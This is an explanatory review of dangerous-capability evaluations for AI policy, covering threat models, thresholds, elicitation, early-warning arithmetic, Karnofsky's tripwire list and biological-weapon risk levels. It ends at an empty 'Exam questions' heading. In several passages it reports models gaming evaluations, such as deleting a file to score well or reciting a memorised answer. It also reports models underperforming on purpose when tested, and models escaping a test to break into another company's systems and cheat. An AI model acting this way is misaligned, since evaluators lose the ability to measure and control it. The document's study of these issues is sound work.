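# Dangerous-capability evaluations as warning indicators: which AI capabilities should alarm policymakers, and how threat models select them

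## What dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to warn of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as guiding an untrained person through the production of a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers, usually before release, and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The tests are meant to show in time when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most of the companies describe in advance the capability levels that would pose severe risk, and compare test results with those levels.

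*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) made the early case for treating dangerous-capability evaluations as a separate class of test. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They wrote that developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but that very few tests addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's control, earning money and running further AI systems).

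At the end of that year, Google reported on tests for five of the nine in its technical report *Gemini* (2023). The strongest Gemini models solved various entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. As autonomous agents, they were not close to succeeding at most tasks relevant to self-proliferation. Without hints, they generally failed to notice opportunities to tamper with the infrastructure around them. Google also ran studies of persuasion and deception with human participants. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was then first author of a study devoted to such tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

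### From threat model to trigger

A test score serves as a warning only as part of a chain made up of a threat model, a critical capability, a test, a threshold and a trigger.

Suppose a newspaper gives a weekly prize for its cryptic crossword, and the editor fears that AI will ruin the competition. Her threat model describes how that would happen. People who cannot solve cryptic clues get a model to fill in the grid, post it before the deadline and take the prize from the real solvers. At present the wordplay stops them, because dictionaries and search engines are little help with it. So the critical capability is solving a complete cryptic grid. Spelling and general knowledge also matter, but cheats can already look those up. The editor tests a model on 100 newly commissioned crosswords, which cannot have been in any model's training data. She sets the threshold at 40 complete grids, because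 she thinks cheats would start to crowd out honest entrants at that point. The trigger is a rule that specifies who must act and how. Once a model completes 40 grids, the competition manager must replace postal entries with a supervised final.

Each link can fail separately. If the cheats buy their answers from an early subscriber, the test accurately measures something they don't rely on. If nobody wrote down the trigger, the editor has a score of 40 and no agreement on whether to act on it.

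Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build evaluations at the security firm Pattern Labs, follow much the same steps in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, but they start with the decision the test has to inform and then turn to the threat model. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year, one jurisdiction, and developers employed at the facilities themselves. That last restriction shortens the list of capabilities considerably. An insider can already program and knows the system, so neither general coding skill nor outside reconnaissance is critical. But the insider lacks the ability to move from one machine in the network to the next while still running malicious code. The threshold in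 the example is code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time, and the official can adjust that threshold to the security products the facilities run.

Gekker and colleagues look for critical capabilities in three places: the bottlenecks that slow attackers down, the hardest parts of the work, and skills that would let an attacker greatly scale up an attack. They also want experts to work out their disagreements while designing the test, so that experts can agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold once the results are in. For this reason they prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of the harm, so experts could still dispute how test scores relate to harm after seeing the results, which is the worst time for such a dispute.

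### Capability, propensity and circumstances

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. In the crossword case, a model may be able to complete the grid but refuse when a user mentions the prize. Shevlane and colleagues built their scheme on this distinction, with one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and another, called alignment evaluations, for the propensity to use them harmfully. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model can have one without the other: an obedient model can help a malicious user, and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage.

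Neither trait determines how much harm a model will do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds affordances to the list, meaning roughly what the model's surroundings let it do, such as search the web, run code or send messages. The risk also depends on how many people have access to the model and who they are. CSIS treats each actor as already having some of what they need to cause harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges, so the explanation is of little use to a lone novice and more useful to a state with industrial facilities and trained staff.

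Warning systems start from capability because a model's other traits change more easily. Users can trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and a tool it lacks today may be added next month. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. This rule leaves the model's propensity to cause harm for a separate inquiry, which has its own difficulties.

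An ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how far that performance moves a particular actor towards a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has. These results can differ sharply. Suppose a crossword has 30 clues and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the clues were independent, it would complete about 21 grids in 100. At 97% per clue, it would complete about 40. The gain is only two points on a benchmark of single clues, but it takes the model across the editor's threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, similarly cautions that when a model is near a threshold, small benchmark gains may reflect real progress towards danger.

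Benchmarks can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Gekker and colleagues cite a well-known hacking competition that several groups have used to rate models' cyber skills. Some of its puzzles amount to searching a maze or walking through a tree of data, so a model can solve them without being any more useful to an attacker.

Developers therefore combine methods, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three. The fastest, which takes days, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment takes up to a couple of weeks and tests for one capability that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory skill among novices. A threat simulation runs a large part of the scenario from end to end. In the biological version, novices carry out a harmless imitation of the steps, some with the model and some without. The difference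 in their success is the uplift, meaning the help the model gives beyond what people could get elsewhere. A threat simulation comes closest to measuring the risk directly, but it is too expensive to repeat for every model.

### What a score can establish

When a model passes a test by really doing the task, the pass is nearly conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities and treats it as conclusive. But a model can score well without doing the task. Gekker and colleagues cite a hacking exercise in which a model never opened the file it was supposed to examine. Instead, it wrote out a command together with the output it expected, including the hidden answer, because the puzzle had been in its training data. In another case, a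 debugging task scored the model on matching the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, returned an empty string and got a nearly perfect score.

Failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on the people running the test as well as on the model. A model may score well below its ceiling if the testers do too little elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through better prompts, more computing time per answer, software tools, extra training, and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model plan and act over many steps). In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, the figure rose to 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

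How much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on whom the test is meant to represent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice asks developers to match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions of a model that refuse less, since even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators from outside the company often get limited access, information and time, so their negative findings deserve less confidence.

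A model may also fail by luck, a smaller problem that statistics can deal with. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model cannot do something as a hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a worrying success rate, runs independent trials, and checks whether the results rule that rate out. In the simplest case, every trial fails. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Excluding a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence requires this probability to be below 0.05, which takes 299 straight failures. Twenty failures exclude only rates above about 14%. Even 299 failures cover only one combination of prompts, tools and scaffolding, and if that combination elicits the capability badly, more trials won't show what the model can do with a better one.

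Two more shortcuts weaken the evidence. For legal and safety reasons, evaluators seldom run the dangerous task. They use a proxy, such as a harmless organism in place of a pathogen or a practice network in place of a real one. Gekker and colleagues note that Phuong and colleagues ran their tests without internet access for safety, although a real attacker would normally be online. Evaluators also save money with rule-out tests, which are easier than the dangerous task. If a model cannot answer textbook questions in virology, it is unlikely to coach anyone through the laboratory work, so a laboratory trial is unnecessary.

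A rule-out test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails it. A pass doesn't prove that the model has the capability, since the test is easier than the real task, but it removes the reassurance. This happened with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post, reviews four biology tests that OpenAI reported. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. On the others, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help, but according to the post, nothing in the four results showed that they were still short of it. Once models pass the easy tests, evaluators need harder and more realistic ones, up to what the AI-policy writer Holden Karnofsky calls a limit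 evaluation, the most demanding test anyone could run in practice. These tests cost far more, and they are needed just when a model may be close to the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy. They accept that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities. They also accept that evaluations can in principle measure the risk of misuse of an existing model, if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what it can do. Evaluators have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose them if someone steals the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it up. Barnett and Thiergart also see limits that more testing cannot remove. Tests cannot set an upper bound on capabilities, because evaluators have no way of knowing when they have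 elicited everything. Nobody can test for a danger that no threat model includes. A model acting on its own account might also use abilities that its testers never found, or recognise the test and underperform on purpose.

A lower bound on a model's ability is enough to justify precautions. If a model has done the dangerous thing, or has passed the last known bottleneck, developers can restrict it without knowing the upper limit of its ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model passes every identifiable bottleneck in a scenario, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree that a lower bound is enough. They say that evaluations can mark the latest moment to act, and they recommend conservative red lines at which development halts.

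The main disagreement is over what to conclude when a model does not show a dangerous capability. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its defined levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, on the ground that it should lack the capabilities needed for severe harm. Barnett and Thiergart reject this inference, and the Naptime figures are a good reason to distrust it when evaluators have done little to elicit the model's capabilities. A margin of caution helps, but Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests restrict useful models needlessly, and that people may have stopped believing the warnings by the time one is right. On balance, evidence of a dangerous capability can justify safeguards by itself, but a negative result can justify a release only with evidence of how hard the evaluators tried and how far short the model fell.

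### Why a warning needs lead time

Safeguards take time to build, so developers need an alert threshold, a score below the critical level, at which to begin preparing. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level.

Simple arithmetic shows how much lower the alert has to be. Let T be the capability threshold, L the time needed to build the safeguards and D the time in which the measured capability doubles. During the building period the capability doubles L/D times, so a model now at level A will reach A × 2^(L/D). Setting that equal to T gives

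A = T × 2^(−L/D)

If the safeguards take eight months to build and the capability doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the alert should be set at a quarter of the threshold T. The editor, whose threshold is 40 grids, should start looking for a hall when a model completes 10, because she can expect 20 four months later and 40 after eight months. These numbers are illustrative, but the alert level is sensitive to them. If the doubling time were two months, the alert would fall to a sixteenth of the threshold, or between two and three grids, and at that level it would be hard to tell a trend from a fluke.

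L also includes any delay before a test catches the rise. If the editor tests only every four months, a model may pass 10 grids just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so L becomes twelve months and the alert drops to an eighth of the threshold. Google's current definition deals mainly with this gap between tests. It sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, to allow for a model that reaches a critical level before the next assessment. With the same four-month doubling, a two-month gap would put the alert at about 71% of the threshold. That covers the wait for the next test but leaves little time to build anything that is not already under way.

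The formula assumes steady growth and a measurable scale, and neither is certain. The number of grids completed out of 100 cannot keep doubling, so the formula works only for scores far below 100. A scale without a ceiling suits it better, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, for which researchers have published doubling times. Growth may also come in jumps. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways in which the warning fails: the gap between the early sign and the dangerous capability is smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between tests, or one improvement produces both at once. Better elicitation can have the same effect suddenly. An alert set at a quarter of the threshold allows for a fourfold rise, but Project Naptime's first-attempt result was a fourteenfold rise without a new model.

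An early alert is useful only if the developer acts on it. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. Version 3.1, from April 2026, calls for a response plan, usually built around safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the developer decide after an alert whether the alert was right. Barnett and Thiergart expect strong economic and political pressure at that point to conclude that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping. A tripwire, which is a threshold with an advance commitment to act, is meant to settle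 the decision before that pressure arises.

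## Karnofsky's list of tripwire capabilities

Until late 2024, most proposals for which capabilities should trigger a tripwire came from AI companies, which published lists without explaining how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) made the fullest public attempt to choose capabilities by stated criteria. He wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. It lists five criteria and six capabilities that he thought might meet them.

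### If-then commitments

Karnofsky selected the tripwires for use in if-then commitments. In such a commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. In an example from his earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, capability X is advising a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The safeguards must reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice from the model and make it very unlikely that terrorists will obtain its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

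People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also helps companies plan, since a company that expects the capability in two years knows when its security team has to be ready.

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, and in 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow once the practice had matured. In the meantime, he allowed for an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival that does not comply is close to building a more capable model. The clause keeps careful developers from falling behind careless ones, but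 it also makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip safeguards.

### What the five criteria exclude

A capability qualifies as a tripwire only if it has a plausible threat model. Karnofsky means that an AI model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if it were widely deployed without special safeguards. This requirement excludes impressive skills that lead to no particular harm, as well as help that anyone can get from a textbook.

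The safeguards must also be hard to build. If a developer can remove a risk quickly and easily, it can do so as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, so an elaborate advance commitment is unnecessary. Karnofsky gives three examples of safeguards that are hard enough: getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably without refusing nearly everything, protecting its weights from thieves who may have inside help, and detecting or preventing a model's pursuit of power for its own ends.

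Damage is the criterion that most visibly narrows the list. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The bar is high because safeguards have downsides too, including delays to useful applications, and the expected damage they prevent should outweigh those downsides. How high it is depends on what "nontrivial" and "substantial" mean. If they mean 1% and 10%, both thresholds equal an expected loss of $1 billion. If "nontrivial" means 5%, the first threshold rises to $5 billion, and some threats that met it at 1% no longer qualify.

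Damage must also stay high after people have had time to respond, which is why AI-assisted fraud is not on the list. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but Karnofsky expects the first incidents to make banks spend more on detection, partly using the same kind of AI. Losses might then fall before they became large enough to count. An engineered epidemic would give people much less opportunity to learn from early incidents.

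The description of a tripwire must also be precise enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test that is practical to run. Karnofsky quotes company policies that refer to "meaningfully improved assistance" or to significantly enabling a non-expert. Two competent teams could build very different tests from such phrases. He leaves most forms of manipulation off his list because they don't meet this requirement. Many people worry about them, but he found few plans for testing them with a concrete link to a particular risk outside politics.

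Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and he imagines the AI as a remote worker who can write code and use the internet but cannot act as a spy in person. He also leaves out a capability when another tripwire should give earlier warning. For instance, automated research in robotics or surveillance could be dangerous, but he expects automated AI research to come first because developers are working directly towards it and the experiments give quick results.

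### The six tripwires

Karnofsky drew his candidates from four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. As far as he knew, these covered all the major efforts of this kind.

| Tripwire | Threat | Actor | Damage estimate | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | The model replaces an expert adviser, so many more people can make a known type of weapon | A person with a college education, some time and money, and no relevant expertise | Trillions of dollars or more, by comparison with COVID-19 | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of equal difficulty, with and without the model |
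| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Several states secretly match what a well-funded team of top experts could do in 2023 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Possibly well above a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| General cyber operations | Large-scale attacks on power and water plants, or theft of secrets and model weights | A moderately resourced state programme that reaches the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Operators of that standard attempt top-tier attacks on consenting organisations |
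| Discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Serious flaws appear faster than defenders can repair them | Attackers in general, or a state with stolen weights | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year | Specialists work with the model and see whether they find and exploit flaws much faster |
| Persuasion | Distorted elections, and easier conversion of money into political power | Professional persuaders, especially those willing to break usage rules | Hard to quantify | Experts try to beat the best existing cost per changed vote in randomised trials |
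| AI research and development | Progress becomes so fast that other dangers outrun the safeguards | Developers, states with stolen weights, or AI systems with goals of their own | Speculative, up to human extinction in some accounts | The model does the work of leading AI researchers, while developers watch for faster progress |

The damage estimates vary considerably in quality. Karnofsky bases his estimate for basic weapons on the losses from COVID-19. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, supports a high figure with a simple model that puts the expected cost at about $100 billion a year if AI enabled many more science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. That is far above Karnofsky's threshold, which requires only a nontrivial chance of a single loss on that scale.

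Cyberattack is a weaker case, as Karnofsky acknowledges. His main precedent is NotPetya, malicious software that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 2017. In many years no attack comes close, and he thought damage was generally trending downward. His estimate for the tripwire on software flaws therefore meets the lower half of his bar at best. Persuasion has no damage figure. Banks' ability to adapt counts against including fraud, but Karnofsky does not ask in the same way whether voters would adapt to persuasive machines. His second reason for including persuasion is that a sharp rise could warn of more extreme abilities, such as an AI system persuading a company's employees to lift the restrictions on it.

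Karnofsky acknowledges that the list is rough. The threat models came from conversations with company teams, staff of the US and UK AI safety institutes, and specialists. He and several collaborators then informally estimated the damage with and without safeguards. None of this threat modelling had yet produced an in-depth public report, and he left significant objections unanswered. In a companion article published by Carnegie six days later (Karnofsky, 2024), he defended early release and revision as perhaps the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. He argued that companies should not wait for a consensus before committing to safeguards, since they were not waiting for one before building larger models.

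Where a tripwire needs a number, he generally gives an illustrative one in a footnote and invites readers to adjust it. The notes to his primer describe the novice weapon-maker as someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and define a substantial chance of success as, for instance, more than 10%. Whether 10% is the right level depends on how many people try each year, which testing a model can't establish. At a 10% success rate, one attempt a year would lead to about one successful attack a decade, while ten attempts a year would lead to about one a year.

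He also discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that, through her, he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to guess which way this might bias him, since strict tripwires would cost those companies money but might also suit them better than rules devised by outsiders. A bigger concern is that the list came from a small circle of people. Company staff working on tripwires helped shape the threat models, so the similarity between his list and company policies is only weak evidence that either covers the right dangers.

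### From limit evaluations to cheaper tests

Karnofsky intends limit evaluations as a backstop and counts only tests that someone could in principle run and use within a year or so. If a model succeeds at one, he argues, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly. The model may still be harmless in practice, because success under controlled conditions does not guarantee success outside them, but nobody would have a practical way to find out.

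He also uses limit evaluations to design cheaper tests, as in his primer's example of biological weapons. The design starts with an experiment that nobody could conduct, in which novices with and without the model try to make and release a real weapon. The limit evaluation is the nearest feasible version, a threat simulation that covers only the hardest parts of the work and uses a pathogen that cannot spread among humans.

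An intermediate experiment puts a human expert in the model's place and lets only one of two groups of novices consult the expert through a chat program. Evaluators can see from the transcripts where novices get stuck and what advice helps them, then turn those sticking points into quick automated questions. For example, they can show a model a participant's photograph of a failing procedure and compare its diagnosis with the expert's. The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, which take almost no time to run.

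The experiment with a human expert can also test the threat model before any AI system is involved. If novices still fail with a real specialist advising them by chat, an equally good AI adviser is unlikely to be enough, and the tripwire is in the wrong place. Karnofsky cites a related precedent for state programmes, the Nth Country Experiment. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to judge how easily other countries might do so.

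A cheap test can help rule out danger only if it measures a skill needed to pass the limit evaluation. As an invented example, suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could pass the limit evaluation. Models that could pass it fail the cheap test 10% of the time, and other models fail the cheap test 80% of the time. If the new model fails the cheap test, the chance that it could pass the limit evaluation drops from 20% to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 53%, which is alarming but far from proof.

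METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers of less advanced models, applies the same reasoning. A model counts as below the hazard level only if it scores under the chosen cut-off on every listed benchmark, and METR advises setting the cut-offs well below expert performance. On one set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. o1-preview, a 2024 model, was already within six points of the experts, so it would not count as below the hazard level if the cut-off were set well below expert performance.

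The harder tests needed at that point are slow to build. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, sees why if-then commitments appeal to people with different expectations of AI progress, but argues that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play. Karnofsky acknowledges the difficulty most plainly for AI research, where some important tasks may take months and a lot of computing power before anyone can tell whether the work was good.

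### Other ways of choosing

In March 2024, nine months before Karnofsky's paper, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing had agreed on five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
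- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The Beijing list overlaps with Karnofsky's on weapons, cyberattack and AI research, but its red lines are prohibitions. They don't specify what to do with a model that could cross a line but has strong safeguards, a case that if-then commitments address. Their wording also leaves a lot to interpretation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) finds that the criteria for meaningful human approval in the line on self-improvement remain unclear. One advantage of the Beijing list is its line on deception, which concerns the reliability of the tests themselves. None of Karnofsky's six tripwires covers this, and he mentions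 evasion of oversight only as a possible later addition.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covered more kinds of risk than Karnofsky in their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk thresholds. They wrote for the companies that had promised in 2024 to say when a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Like Karnofsky, they preferred usable thresholds now to perfect ones later. Their eight categories add deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption to the usual domains. Several of these harms build up over many small cases, and Karnofsky tends to leave them out because he looks for single large catastrophes.

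In the second part of the CSIS guide, Carter Musheno ranks capabilities by the barriers they remove for a particular actor. He calls the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor a gate. The actor's existing money, skill, materials and staff bring it closer to the gate, and AI may bring it closer still. A capability is dangerous if it materially weakens a barrier to a credible harm. It is significantly dangerous if it lets more people succeed, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. Musheno wants evaluators to report which barriers remain after the model has helped, and whether the same capability would help defenders.

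The height of a gate represents how difficult a harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. The CSIS scheme and Karnofsky's damage bar can therefore rank the same domains in nearly opposite order. Musheno places cyberattack closest to realisation because it takes place entirely on computers. Biology comes next, held back by materials and laboratory work, and nuclear weapons are the most distant. Karnofsky's damage estimates are highest for biological weapons and much lower for cyberattack. Policymakers need both rankings, since a catastrophe that is hard to cause and a modest harm that is easy to cause may deserve similar attention. However, Musheno's scheme has no unit of distance, so it can help them choose what to test but cannot set the level that should trigger an alarm.

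### Whether the alarm belongs on the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) question the practice of judging safety by examining a model. Their clearest example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. The model could therefore refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

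They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concern general biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. In their view, it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Instead, they would put defences where attackers use the output, with email scanners, website blocklists, and detection of automated accounts on social media. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in itself, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

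This objection applies more strongly to certain safeguards than to warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor want adversarial testing to give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models, so that defenders can prepare. One ability they would watch for is automating a complete cyberattack, from gathering personal information to hiding the traces, which is close to Karnofsky's concerns. They also ask evaluators to measure the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, as Karnofsky's first criterion does. On biology, they argue that information is already available online and that the hard part is practical work. That counts against using a quiz on pathogens, but Karnofsky's limit evaluation measures whether a model helps novices with the practical work.

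Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some interventions make sense for the model and others for the wider system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Karnofsky also allows for both, noting that tight enough control of materials and DNA synthesis could keep the biological risk low even if a capable model existed. But such controls may arrive late. According to CSIS, the US health department issued a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical fields. That might give society time to adapt, although an attacker can use a new model without waiting for a hospital or power company to adopt it.

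A list of tripwires could accommodate their advice by attaching outside defences to each entry, so that a warning about biology would lead to stricter DNA screening as well as stricter refusals. But an if-then commitment binds a developer, and no developer can order a DNA supplier to screen its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a company has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can with its own model, because it may discover a danger it cannot fix and would then have to release the model knowingly. They want third parties with better incentives to lead the testing, which would not change the list of capabilities.

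The dispute gained a practical example in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the emphasis on keeping such models from bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening the computer systems that attackers will target. Better tripwires would not solve the concentration of power, because the more dangerous a capability seems, the stronger the case for restricting it to a few people or organizations. Somebody outside the company has to decide who they should be.

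### Threats the list leaves out

Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can test for a danger missing from every threat model, a problem for any list of this kind. Karnofsky concedes that risks nobody has thought of may prove more important than those on his list, but he replies that many threats call for the same protection. Securing a model's weights against biological terrorists and foreign intelligence services, for example, also helps against a thief with a purpose nobody foresaw. He also proposes a formal survey of all plausible threats. His tripwire for AI research covers some unknown dangers indirectly, because very fast progress could produce many at once.

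A list may also include the right capability but assign it to the wrong actor. Karnofsky's two cyber tripwires mainly concern people using a model, often in a state programme. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A tripwire for cyber skill could have flagged the models as dangerous, but safeguards designed to stop a malicious customer would have done little to contain them. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had argued in April, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that policymakers should treat Mythos as a problem of losing control of an AI system as well as one of misuse. Karnofsky's format allows for this, since it can list several actors for each capability,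 with separate safeguards for each actor.

Slow and diffuse harms are harder to fit into the list. Karnofsky says that if-then commitments suit dangers that people can anticipate and prevent, and that harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by reacting as they are noticed. His damage bar reflects this limitation, since a thousand separate harms of $100 million each add up to $100 billion without any one of them being a catastrophe. Lowering the bar would put more such harms on the list but would not make them easier to test for before release. For example, how far AI displaces workers depends on employers' choices and on how many models they use, so early signs are more likely to appear in employment figures than in a laboratory.

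## Biological weapons and the tests of help to novices

Karnofsky's damage estimates are highest for biological weapons, and biological risk was also what first led Anthropic and OpenAI to release models under their stricter safeguards, in 2025. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that their models could help an amateur make a weapon, though neither had shown that they could.

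### More attackers, or new weapons

Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gives the simplest reason, which is that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. A capable model could supply some of the expertise. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in the world want to start an epidemic and only one of them has the skills. If a model gives 19 more of them the skills, the number of dangerous people rises from one to 20, although nobody's intentions have changed.

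The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people working on biological risks cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose nerve-gas attack on Tokyo trains in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. They fear that AI would make such attacks easier for similar groups. The newspaper also describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used several chatbots for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda. Its weapons example involves explosives, so the research is evidence that violent groups seek technical help from chatbots, but not that they can make much progress towards biological weapons.

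A well-funded team of specialists, perhaps working for a state, may already know how to make existing weapons, and so gain little from a model that explains standard methods. The danger is that a model could do the work of the few leading scientists the team cannot hire, and help it design a new weapon.

Anthropic's policy has a level for each threat. A model reaches CB-1 (short for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of public notes on the policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace rare experts in developing new weapons.

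OpenAI's High and Critical levels divide in nearly the same way, as do Karnofsky's basic and advanced tripwires. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the line.

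### Exam questions

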